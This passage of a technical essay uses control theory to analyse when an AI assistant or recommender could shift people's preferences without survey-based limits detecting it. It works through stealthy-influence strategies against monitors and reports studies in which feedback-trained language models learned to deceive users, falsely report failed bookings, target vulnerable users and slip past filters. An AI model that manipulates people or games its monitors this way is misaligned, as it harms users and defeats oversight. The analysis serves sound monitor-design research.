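Control theorists call the exceptional values in the middle row invariant zeros. The example of the viewer whose recommender promotes short videos has one at 0.9, because the determinant of M(s) is s − 0.9. An audit that starts late can still miss a lost wish to read, but the loss shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step. When every invariant zero has a magnitude below 1, as here, hidden deviations die out on their own. Eising and Trentelman call this property strong detectability.

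A designer may care about only some combinations of preferences. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) gives a test for whether a chosen combination must be zero whenever the measurements are zero. For the assistant that can nudge both trusts freely, only multiples of the sum of the trusts pass this test.

### The counting rule

With n preferences, m independent influences and k measurement channels, M(s) has n + m columns and n + k rows. A matrix with more columns than rows cannot have full column rank, so full column rank requires at least as many channels as independent influences.

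Counting over time leads to the same rule. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) gives the condition for staying hidden over a fixed period, which is that the effects of all earlier pushes, carried forward by A and multiplied by C, must add up to zero at each measurement. In a year, the assistant makes 104 nudges, two each week, and the survey produces 52 index values. That gives 104 free numbers and 52 equations, so at least 52 independent plans leave the index unchanged. A second year of measurements doubles both counts, so some plans still leave the index unchanged.

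With unequal fading, one index is enough for the assistant with a fixed number of slots, which can only transfer trust from Q to P or back. B is again the single column (1, −1), and M(s) is

| | p | q | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in P | s − 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Trust in Q | 0 | s − 0.5 | 1 |
| Index | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Its determinant is 0.4 whatever the value of s, so the system is strongly observable.

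The auditor has to wait, however. A transfer of size v does not affect the first index value after it, because CB = 0. It raises the second by 0.4v, because CAB = 0.4. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* defines the intrinsic delay of a system as the smallest i for which CAⁱB is not zero, which is 1 here. Solving the equations for the two trusts gives

p(t) = 2.5 [z(t+1) − 0.5 z(t)]

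q(t) = −2.5 [z(t+1) − 0.9 z(t)]

so the auditor can calculate this week's trusts once next week's index arrives. The factor 2.5 is 1 divided by the difference between the fading rates. With rates of 0.9 and 0.85 it rises to 20, and so does the effect of any error in the index. With equal rates, as before, the transfer never affects the index.

An auditor who wants to determine each influence quickly needs more channels. Yong, Zhu and Frazzoli (2013), in *A Unified Filter for Simultaneous Input and State Estimation*, require that the next measurement after each influence be enough to determine it, along with the unknown starting state. They show that there must then be more channels than influences, unless the numbers of channels, influences and state variables are all equal.

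Having enough measurements does not guarantee detection. In an example from Darouach, a system has one unknown influence and two measurements. Both measurements can stay at zero while the influence and all three state variables are non-zero and fade together.

Left invertibility also depends on where the channels sit. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives a condition that a designer can check on a diagram. In the diagram, arrows run from each influence to the variables it changes, from each variable to those it affects, and from variables to the channels that record them. The system is left invertible for almost all values of the numbers in the model if every influence can be traced to a channel along its own path, with no two paths sharing a point. Without such paths, no values make the system left invertible.

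They apply this to a power network with three generators, two unknown inputs and two measurements, the angle and frequency of the first generator. There are as many measurements as inputs, but every path from the inputs to the measurements passes through the same two variables, which are arranged so that only one path can use them at a time. In their simulation, the inputs make the second and third generators unstable while the first appears normal. Replacing the frequency measurement with one from another part of the network makes the system left invertible. Two survey questions that both record a general trust in the news would have the same defect as the original pair of measurements.

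### A system that can write any text

The number m in the counting rule is the rank of B, which is the number of independent directions in which the system can push preferences. A recommender with a million videos has m = 2 if every video pushes preferences in some combination of the same two directions. A system that writes free text can argue for one thing and against another in any proportion, so its m could be as large as n, the number of preferences in the model.

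If m equals n, some push can always offset whatever A does to the preference state, so the system can hold the person at any deviation e for which C e = 0. Only a C of rank n prevents this. Each round of measurements must then determine the entire preference state by itself, and repeating a smaller survey does not help.

A weaker assumption is that the system can push in any direction, but in only a few at once. *Invertibility of Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Sparse Inputs* (Poe, Mallada and Vidal, 2024) derives exact conditions for recovering such influences and shows that recovery, where possible, takes a finite number of steps. If the assistant can nudge only one source a week, its first nudge always moves the index, so it cannot leave the baseline undetected. Finding out which source it nudged is harder. An index that is 1, 0.9 and 0.81 above its baseline in three successive weeks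 could come from one nudge of 1 to trust in P, or from nudges of 1, 0.4 and 0.36 to trust in Q.

Text may not meet this condition. One message may affect few preferences, but each step in the model covers the whole time between surveys, and a week of conversation can affect many preferences. The condition is also laborious to check. To be sure of identifying any three active influences, Pasqualetti and colleagues' method requires ruling out invariant zeros for every set of six. With fifty possible influences, there are almost 16 million such sets.

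An auditor can also monitor the system's actions. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* that a detector that checks a machine's inputs is more capable than one that checks its outputs. When an AI assistant influences a person, the inputs to the person are the texts the assistant writes. A log of these texts, like a log of nudges, is only as useful as the model of how they affect the person.

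### What a monitor has to know

Pasqualetti and colleagues call an influence undetectable if some starting state would have produced the same measurements without any influence. They compare three kinds of monitor.

A static monitor checks measurements taken at the same moment against one another. It cannot detect influence on the state, because the measurements will be consistent with whatever state results. An influence limit goes further by comparing the measurements with a baseline, which gives the values they should have had.

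A dynamic monitor is also given A and C and uses the whole record of measurements. It misses an influence only if the influence follows a hidden course of the kind M(s) describes. Pasqualetti and colleagues build such a monitor in the second part of their paper. It runs a copy of the model beside the real system and, at each moment, corrects the copy by a multiple of the gap between predicted and actual measurements. If the copy starts in the right state and the influence is detectable, the gap stays at zero only when there is no influence. If the starting state is unknown, the gap takes time to close even without influence, and the monitor may miss any influence that fades at least as fast as the gap closes.

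An active monitor adds its own test signals, as an auditor would by inserting chosen stories into the reader's feed. In a linear model, this doesn't help in the worst case, because the known signal's effect adds to the other effects, and subtracting it leaves the original problem. In the model of Biechy and colleagues, a forced run of failures could expose some biased users only because those users responded nonlinearly.

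Random measurement errors add to the record in the same way as test signals. An influence that error-free measurements cannot show stays hidden when there are errors, and the errors can hide other influences as well.

### How strongly a change shows

Rank tests answer only yes or no. The observability Gramian measures how strongly a change affects the index. It is the matrix

W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (A²)ᵀCᵀCA² + …

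where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The sum is finite if all deviations fade. For a deviation e that the system leaves alone, eᵀWe equals z(0)² + z(1)² + z(2)² + …, the total of the squared changes in the index. The smallest eigenvalue of W is the smallest such total for any deviation of length 1.

With one index and fading rates a and b, the entries on the diagonal of W are 1/(1 − a²) and 1/(1 − b²), and the other two are both 1/(1 − ab). For rates of 0.9 and 0.5, this gives

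W = [ 5.26, 1.82 ; 1.82, 1.33 ]

with eigenvalues of about 5.98 and 0.62. The deviation that shows least is a rise of 0.36 in trust in P combined with a fall of 0.93 in trust in Q. For rates of 0.9 and 0.85, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.10, and for equal rates it is zero.

These numbers determine how large a change must be to be detectable. Suppose the errors in the index values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent from week to week. Consider a test for one known pattern of change that gives a false alarm in 5% of cases without influence and detects 80% of real changes. For this test, the squared changes in the index must add up to about 6.2σ². In the least visible direction, the deviation must then be at least 3.2σ long when the rates are 0.9 and 0.5, and 7.9σ when they are 0.9 and 0.85. If the pattern isn't known in advance, the deviation must be larger.

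### The largest change behind a given measurement

The Gramian and the rank test for observability both assume that influence has stopped. Security researchers use a measure that allows for continued influence, called the output-to-output gain. *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems* (2025) defines it with two outputs, one that records what an attacker damages and one that the detector monitors. The gain is the largest sum of squares the first output can reach while the second output's sum of squares stays at or below 1. For an influence limit, the first output is the deviation e and the second is the measured deviation z.

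If the assistant can nudge both trusts freely, the gain is infinite. If it can only transfer trust from Q to P, the formulas for p and q give the gain exactly. With rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the gain in squared distance is 36.6, so the overall distance can be up to 6.05 times the measured one. The same factor applies to a threshold on each week's value. If the index stays within ε of its baseline every week, the distance is at most 6.05ε. A designer who wants to keep the distance below 1 could therefore set the threshold at about 0.165.

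The assistant reaches this worst case with trust transfers of about 7ε a week in alternating directions. A steady transfer produces a distance of only 1.27 times the change in the index.

| Fading rates of P and Q | Smallest eigenvalue of W | Distance per unit of index, worst transfers | Distance per unit of index, steady transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 6.05 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 0.10 | 53 | 3.6 |
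| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

The gain can also be infinite for a system that is left invertible. If Q loses twice as much trust as P gains in each transfer, B is (1, −2), the determinant of M(s) is 1.3 − s, and 1.3 is an invariant zero. The assistant makes a transfer of 0.01, which lowers the index by 0.01 for one week. A second transfer, of −0.001, returns the index to its baseline and leaves trust 0.008 above baseline for P and 0.008 below for Q. If the assistant then transfers 0.4 times the deviation in P each week, the index stays at its baseline while both deviations grow by 30% a week. After twenty weeks they are +1.52 and −1.52. Because the first transfer can be made as small as needed, only a threshold of exactly zero would be certain to catch it, and no real survey allows such a threshold.

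A cap on pushes would end this growth. With transfers of at most 0.1, the assistant could no longer keep up once the deviation in P passed 0.25. *Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems under Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2025) shows how to calculate the worst case when both the pushes and the measured change are limited. The method is to find numbers γ and ψ such that the total squared damage is at most γ times the total squared measured change plus ψ times the total squared pushes. If those two totals cannot exceed R and E respectively, the total squared damage is at most γR + ψE, and the smallest such bound is the true worst case. According to *Risk-based Security Measure Allocation Against Injection Attacks on Actuators* (2023), a very loose cap on pushes turns this worst case into the output-to-output gain. A very loose detection threshold turns it into the H-infinity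 gain, a standard measure of how far a disturbance of given size can move an unmonitored system.

These figures all depend on the model being right. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, warns that one measure based on attacks with no visible effect at all can change drastically when the parameters change. In the table above, raising one fading rate from 0.5 to 0.85 multiplies the worst-case factor by almost nine. A designer who is unsure of the rates should use the largest factor consistent with the evidence.

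### What can pass as noise

When measurements contain errors, an influence can change them and still go undetected. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) defines an attack as strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess, and as ε-stealthy if no detector can bring the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates below 1 − ε. An attack is strictly stealthy only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the records with and without it is zero. This divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ. For the index with normal errors, it equals the sum of the squared changes in the index, divided by 2σ².

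Since the total grows with time, a steady shift in the index becomes easier to detect the longer it lasts. With the same 5% and 80% as before, the smallest shift that T weeks of surveys can reveal is 2.49σ/√T. Multiplying by the factors for steady transfers gives the distance from the baseline that can pass as noise, here with σ = 1 and after the trusts have settled:

| Weeks of data | Smallest detectable shift in the index | Distance, rates 0.9 and 0.5 | Distance, rates 0.9 and 0.85 |
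|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 13 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 52 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

An auditor gets these results only by combining all the weeks. Checking each week separately at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm a year for 93% of people the system never influenced. To lower that share to 5%, the auditor has to raise the weekly threshold to about 3.1σ. A steady shift must then be 1.2σ for the check to have an 80% chance of catching it within the year, which is three and a half times the shift needed when the auditor averages the whole record.

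Kanwal and Tran's cumulative budget does combine the weeks, but it adds up the sizes of the deviations and ignores their signs, so measurement errors use up the budget. Even without any influence, the errors average 0.8σ in size each week, which adds up to about 41σ over a year. Adding the signed values avoids this because positive and negative errors cancel, but real deviations in opposite directions cancel too.

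How long a change can last also depends on how the designer defines stealth. The definition above fixes ε for all time, which limits the total divergence, so the index must eventually return to its baseline if the influence is to stay ε-stealthy. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) instead limits the divergence per step, so a small shift can last forever. Under its assumptions, the extra error an attack can cause is bounded, and an attack with zero divergence causes none. The assistant with two free nudges doesn't meet those assumptions, because it can move the reader any distance with zero divergence.

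Surveying more people also reduces the error. The average index of 100 readers has a tenth of the error of one reader's index, so a year of data can reveal an average shift of 0.034. But opposite changes in different readers cancel in the average, so this helps protect each person only if the system influences all of them in the same way.

More data cannot remove persistent errors. A person may read a question in the same unusual way every time, and an estimate of the baseline from other people's data may be wrong by the same amount every week. If the baseline of the index is uncertain by 0.2, a steady shift of 0.2 could be a baseline error, even after years of surveys. With fading rates of 0.9 and 0.85, the same shift could also come from a steady transfer that has moved the reader 0.72 from the baseline.

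## Whether an optimiser would move what is not measured

The Kalman decomposition identifies changes in preferences that an AI system could cause without affecting the measurements. Whether the system will cause them depends on its objective (the score that its training or programming raises) and on how thoroughly the optimiser (the procedure that raises the score) searches for ways to raise it.

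A hidden change in a person's preferences may raise the score directly, or it may be a side effect of something else that does. It may also have no effect on the score, in which case only chance moves the person in that direction. The optimiser doesn't need to intend concealment in any of these cases, because it compares scores, and an influence that the limit doesn't register carries no penalty.

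### A limit that increases the total change

Suppose the AI assistant is scored on the reader's trust in news source P, perhaps because P's publisher pays for new subscribers. The reader's trust in each of the two sources can move at most one unit from its baseline, and the survey index is again the sum of the two trust levels. Under the limit, the index can move by at most 0.2.

| Situation | Trust in P | Trust in Q | Index | Distance from baseline |
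|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Limit, assistant can move both trusts | +1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | 1.28 |
| Limit, assistant can move only P | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

Without the limit, the assistant has no reason to change trust in Q. With the limit, each unit by which trust in Q falls allows trust in P to rise by another unit, so the assistant lowers trust in Q by at least 0.8 and still gets the highest possible score. The limit increases the total change from 1 to at least 1.28, and a stricter limit would increase it further. If the index may not move at all, trust in Q has to fall by a full unit, and the total change is 1.41. The limit works as intended only if the assistant cannot change trust in Q.

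If a score is a weighted sum of the deviations, g₁p + g₂q, moving the reader one unit along the hidden direction (1, −1) changes the score by g₁ − g₂. An assistant that benefits only from trust in P has weights 1 and 0, so the hidden change raises its score. If it benefits equally from trust in P and trust in Q, the gain is zero. More generally, hidden changes can't directly raise a score that can be calculated from the same measurements the limit uses. A system trained on clicks and limited by a survey doesn't meet this condition unless the survey answers determine the clicks.

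Even when the score is the index, hidden change can occur as a side effect. Suppose that an even-handed story raises each trust by 0.05, while a partisan story raises trust in P by 0.4 and lowers trust in Q by 0.2. The partisan story adds 0.2 to the index and the even-handed one adds 0.1, so an optimiser with few stories to place selects the partisan one. One partisan story reaches the limit and leaves the reader 0.45 from the baseline, whereas two even-handed stories would reach the same limit and leave the reader 0.14 away. A stricter limit does help here, because the side effect shrinks in proportion to the change in the index.

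If a hidden change does not affect the optimiser's objective, the optimiser has no incentive to cause or prevent it. Random weekly nudges with a standard deviation of 0.1 would still move the difference between the trusts. If that difference fades by a tenth each week, its standard deviation would be 0.23. If it never fades, its standard deviation would be 0.72 after a year. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the system with no incentive, because one that preserves preferences might also block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

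### Paying for one task out of several

Economists have studied a similar problem in the design of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom considered an employer who gives a worker several tasks but can measure the results of only some. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

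In a version with one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus per unit of measured effort, leaving out a correction for risk, is

b₁ − k b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces k units of unmeasured effort. If b₁ and b₂ are both 1, the best bonus is half of what the measured effort is worth when k is 0.5, and zero when k is 1.

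Holmström and Milgrom (1991) prove a related result about a builder who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as courtesy and care, which the homeowner cannot. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities and that the builder will do some work for a flat fee. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all of the builder's attention to the schedule, so the best contract is a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

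*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the argument to AI reward functions. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but cannot easily reward it for accommodating other drivers. Stronger rewards for speed may therefore make the car less considerate. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on the same economics to explain how AI systems exploit gaps in their evaluation.

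These results depend on tasks competing for the worker's attention. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, k is negative and the best bonus is larger than b₁. An AI assistant does not have a similarly limited amount of attention to divide, and raising a reader's trust in P need not lower trust in Q. In the news example, the limit creates the competition, because once the index reaches 0.2, the assistant can raise P further only by lowering Q. If every story that raised P by one unit also raised Q by half a unit, and the assistant had no other way to lower Q, the limit would keep P at or below 0.13.

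### Attributes that the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an AI system whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about. The world in their model has several attributes, and the person is better off with more of each. A shared resource constraint prevents all of them from rising without limit, and each has a minimum. The system raises a proxy, a score that depends on only some of the attributes.

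Their first theorem is that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that is included. The news assistant makes the same exchange when it lowers Q to make room under the limit for a higher P.

In their example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with each attribute at 5. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. Fully optimising the proxy then raises these two to 7.07 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, for a utility of 14.1.

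The second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation must eventually do harm. The main condition is roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for preferences. Preferences compete for some things, such as a reader's time, but a person can come to trust both sources more. The model also assumes that more of every attribute is better, by a standard that never changes. But more trust in Q may be good or bad for the reader, and an AI system that changes preferences may also change the standard the reader judges by. Where resources are shared, the theorems give a reason to expect omitted preferences to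 change, but they don't show that the change is harmful. The size of the change also depends on how far the preference can move. If trust in Q can fall by only one unit, the second theorem may not apply.

The proxy also has to stay fixed while the system optimises it completely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by revising the proxy regularly. If the system wastes no resources and the proxy includes the attributes that matter most at the time, small improvements in the proxy make the person better off. But the person in their model sees the whole state before choosing each new proxy, and nobody has that information about a hidden preference. They also show that optimisation does no harm if the system keeps every omitted attribute constant, though they consider this difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

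### Language models trained on user feedback

Experiments with language models show how optimisation affects behaviour that the score doesn't capture. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers retrained the model using the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The conversations covered therapy-like support, bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

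The model was almost entirely well behaved at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage harmful choices, agree with extreme political views and mislead users when these responses earned higher ratings. In the booking conversations, users could not see that a booking had failed, so a false report of success often earned a better rating than the truth. Results were similar for Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

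In a further experiment on therapy-like conversations, only some users rewarded harmful replies. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved appropriately with everyone else. It learned to tell the two groups apart even when they differed only in their favourite colour. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to distinguish the groups during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and in 20% of conversations with those who didn't.

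Targeting of this kind would defeat a limit on average influence. If an assistant raises the index by one unit for two readers in a hundred, the average rises by only 0.02. With the survey errors assumed earlier, that is too small to detect with a year of data.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The filters reduced harmful behaviour in some settings. In another, they stopped an overt form of deception, but the model learned a subtler form of steering that the filters often missed. Adding standard safety data had little effect on the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which the harmful training had barely changed.

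False or inflammatory content can also increase when the objective rewards only popularity. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. They then checked each model for five kinds of harmful content. In nine of the ten combinations of model and content type, harmful content became more common, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

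Some relative increases are large, but the levels are often low. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. The experiment doesn't show whether the falsehoods themselves persuaded the audience or just accompanied a more persuasive style. In the news example, the same question is whether a change raises the score itself or is a side effect of another change that does.

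Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for people. In one test from *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 11 of 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty category when researchers told the simulated users to be less polite. El and Zou checked one of their results with human participants, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but the participants did not judge their accuracy.

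In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a message and that about 0.1% of messages receive. They trained three versions, giving this goal a different weight in each alongside helpfulness and safety, and real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
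|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give love reactions at the end of a conversation, and training made the chatbot say goodbye more often. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The lower weight reduced this side effect without removing it. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at that weight, but "bye" still became almost three times as common, which was more than half of the total increase. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an influence on what people want seems especially plausible.

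These experiments show that optimisation can alter a model's behaviour in ways that the score doesn't capture, including ways that some checks miss. None of them measured whether people's preferences changed, so they don't show whether such behaviour moves the hidden part of a real person's preference state.

### Why hidden preferences might stay where they are

A system with a short horizon, meaning that its objective counts only immediate results, gains nothing from changes that raise its score only later. Exposing Bob to conspiracy theories lowers the score at first and raises it later, so such a system would not do this.

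A short horizon doesn't protect the newsreader in the same way. Suppose the assistant can change trust in P and in Q by at most 0.1 each a week, both fade by a tenth each week, and the assistant always aims for the highest trust in P one week later. For two weeks, it raises only P. In the third week, raising P by another 0.1 would take the index to 0.27, so the assistant also lowers Q by 0.07, and then by 0.08 every week after that. The distance from the baseline passes 1 in week 16 and approaches 1.28, the same as with a long horizon, because lowering Q lets P rise further in the same week.

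Short horizons can also be hard to enforce. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the score, and revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. In one test, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero. The best immediate guess is zero for each, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly predictable at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Krueger and colleagues then trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection rewarded results over a longer period, and many learners began to make the high guess. In a simulated recommender, the same method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. A company that repeatedly releases whichever version of its assistant performs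 best over a month could have a similar effect, even if training rewards only the next reply.

Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they extended the horizon from one or two steps to as many as ten. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Their main results came from conversations of one or two turns, so harmful behaviour didn't depend on a long horizon.

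A weak optimiser may fail to find the hidden change. Suppose the news assistant has raised P to 0.2 and left Q alone. Raising P further would break the limit, and lowering Q by itself would gain nothing. A search that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements stops there, at a distance of 0.2. A search that tries both changes together will find that lowering Q lets it raise P further. A search that lets Q drift may also find this, because any chance fall in Q allows P to rise, and restoring Q would then break the limit.

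The strongest protection in the news example comes from putting a cost on all influence. Let the score be trust in P minus c/2 times the squared distance from the baseline, where c sets the size of the cost. The best choices are then:

| c | P and Q without the limit | Distance | P and Q with the limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1, 0 | 1.00 | +1, −0.8 | 1.28 |
| 1 | +1, 0 | 1.00 | +0.6, −0.4 | 0.72 |
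| 2 | +0.5, 0 | 0.50 | +0.35, −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 5 | +0.2, 0 | 0.20 | +0.2, 0 | 0.20 |

When c is above about 0.71, the limit no longer increases the total distance. From c = 1 upwards, the hidden difference between the trusts is 1/c with or without the limit, so only the cost reduces it.

Penalising the true distance would require measuring it, but in this example the designer could penalise the nudges instead, because a steady deviation is always ten times the weekly nudge that maintains it. Existing training methods use a less direct penalty. Han and colleagues penalised their chatbot for departing from the original model's way of responding. This discourages large changes in what the system writes, but a small change in wording can still have a large effect on a reader.

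## What existing models of opinions and preferences imply

An AI system can change the preferences of the viewer and the newsreader undetected because the examples assume preferences that make this possible. Models that researchers built for other purposes are a fairer test of whether such changes can occur, and their results conflict. In one model, almost no preference can change without affecting the ratings. In another, a recommender can change a person's opinion on a whole topic undetected. The models differ in which preferences an influence changes and which ones a measurement reflects, and data from the monitored channel rarely show which model is right.

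### When people rate what changes them

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user by a list of tastes p and an item, such as a video, by a list q of matching attributes. Both lists are vectors of length 1. The user's rating y of the item is q·p, the sum of the products of matching entries, so it is highest when tastes and attributes point the same way. After the user has seen the item, the tastes become

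p + η y q, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how strongly people react. Users move toward items they like and away from items they dislike.

The list q has two roles here. It determines which tastes the item changes, and it determines which tastes the rating reflects. Suppose that η is 0.5 and the recommender shows one user nothing but cookery videos:

| | Cookery | Travel | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
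| Tastes at the start | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Tastes after five cookery videos | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The ratings of cookery videos don't depend on how the rest of the user's taste divides between travel and music, but the recommender hasn't changed that division either, which is still 4 to 3. Rescaling has shrunk both tastes by the same factor, which can be calculated from the ratings because each step divides by √(1 + (2η + η²)y²). In general, no rating depends on the part of p at right angles to every recommended item, and recommendations can only shrink that part as a whole. Apart from this rescaling, it behaves like e₃ in the Kalman decomposition, which is unobservable and which the system cannot influence.

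Hidden influence is much less of a worry in this model. Tastes change only in response to recommendations, so the starting tastes are the baseline. After five videos, the user's tastes are 0.74 from the baseline and the rating has risen by only 0.38, but an auditor who knows the model can calculate the 0.74 from the first and latest ratings.

To recover the whole list of tastes, an auditor needs ratings of varied items. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the recommended items span the space of tastes, no other starting list close to the true one produces the same ratings. If the ratings are also exact and η is known, this holds for every other starting list, however far from the true one. Each rating determines how far the tastes moved and shrank at that step, so the auditor can undo the change and calculate how the user would have rated the next item at the start. Enough of these values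 determine the starting tastes, and the model then gives all the later ones. The paper leaves estimation from noisy ratings to future work.

However, the recommender chooses which items the user rates. It can earn nearly perfect ratings by repeating any item that the user likes even slightly, since the user's tastes converge on that item. If it does this, it never collects varied ratings. An audit that starts late can also miss the recommender's earlier influence. If the recommender switches to travel videos after the five cookery videos, all further ratings depend only on the taste for travel. They would be the same if the earlier videos had strengthened the taste for music instead of cookery.

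Dean and Morgenstern show that recommending a random mix of items can also keep tastes near where they started, whereas always recommending the item closest to the starting tastes pulls the user toward that item. For example, the recommender might randomly show one of two items, each half of the time, whose lists lie 30 degrees to either side of the starting tastes. The sideways pulls then balance, and the tastes stay near their starting point if the user reacts less and less to each new item. If the items lie more than 45 degrees away, any small imbalance grows. The recommender has to know the starting tastes to choose the mix.

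These results all depend on q determining both how people rate an item and how the item changes their preferences. But a cookery video might make viewers want expensive pans even though they rate it only for the recipes. Their wish for pans can then grow without affecting any rating, because the video changes a different combination of preferences from the one the rating reflects. Dean and Morgenstern suggest extending their model to separate behaviour from true preferences.

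### Topics that affect one another

In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, the recommender can promote a separate position on every topic to every user, so B is the identity matrix and every combination of opinions is reachable. How the topics affect one another determines whether any of these combinations are also unobservable.

Take one user without neighbours and two topics: how dangerous global warming is, and whether to tax carbon. The user's view of warming affects the view of the tax, but not the reverse. Let e₁ and e₂ be the deviations on warming and the tax, and let v₁ and v₂ be the gaps between the positions that the recommender promotes and the opinions that the user holds. With plausible numbers in the paper's equations, the deviations change at these rates:

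rate of change of e₁ = −0.5 e₁ + v₁

rate of change of e₂ = 0.5 e₁ − e₂ + v₂

If a survey asks only about warming, C is (1, 0) and CA is (−0.5, 0), so the opinion on the tax is unobservable. The recommender can change that opinion directly through v₂. The general argument's premise about a hidden push therefore holds, and no threshold on the warming question limits how far the opinion on the tax can deviate.

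Now suppose that people who come to support the tax also start to see warming as more dangerous, so that the first line becomes

rate of change of e₁ = −0.7 e₁ + 0.2 e₂ + v₁

CA is now (−0.7, 0.2), and both opinions are observable once the recommender stops. While it continues, the outcome depends on what it can promote:

| Recommender can promote positions on | Only warming affects the other topic | Each topic affects the other |
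|---|---|---|
| Warming only | Deviation on the tax is at most half the largest deviation on warming | The same |
| The tax only | Opinion on the tax can change unseen | A lasting change of 1 on the tax changes the answer on warming by 0.29 |
| Both | Opinion on the tax can change unseen | Opinion on the tax can change unseen if the recommender cancels the effect on warming |

When e₂ is 1, the recommender cancels the effect by promoting a position on warming that is 0.2 below the user's own. So a designer who asks about only one of two topics needs to know how the topics are connected and whether the recommender covers both.

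In the same equations, users' opinions drift toward those of their neighbours. A change in an unsurveyed person's opinion can therefore show up in the answers of a friend who listens to that person, much as a change of opinion on the tax can show up in answers about warming.

The recommender in the paper has access to every user's opinion on every topic, so it has no measurement problem. One term in its objective penalises the squared distance between current opinions and the point where they would settle without recommendations. This penalty depends on users' true opinions, so a platform that sees only part of them could not calculate it.

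### Private and expressed opinions

People don't always say what they think, and a survey answer or a public post may reflect what others are saying. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions*, give each person two opinions on a topic:

expressed opinion = φ × private opinion + (1 − φ) × average opinion that neighbours expressed one step earlier

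The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the person's resilience to pressure to conform. The private opinion also changes, to a weighted mixture of its previous value, the opinions that neighbours express, and the person's initial opinion.

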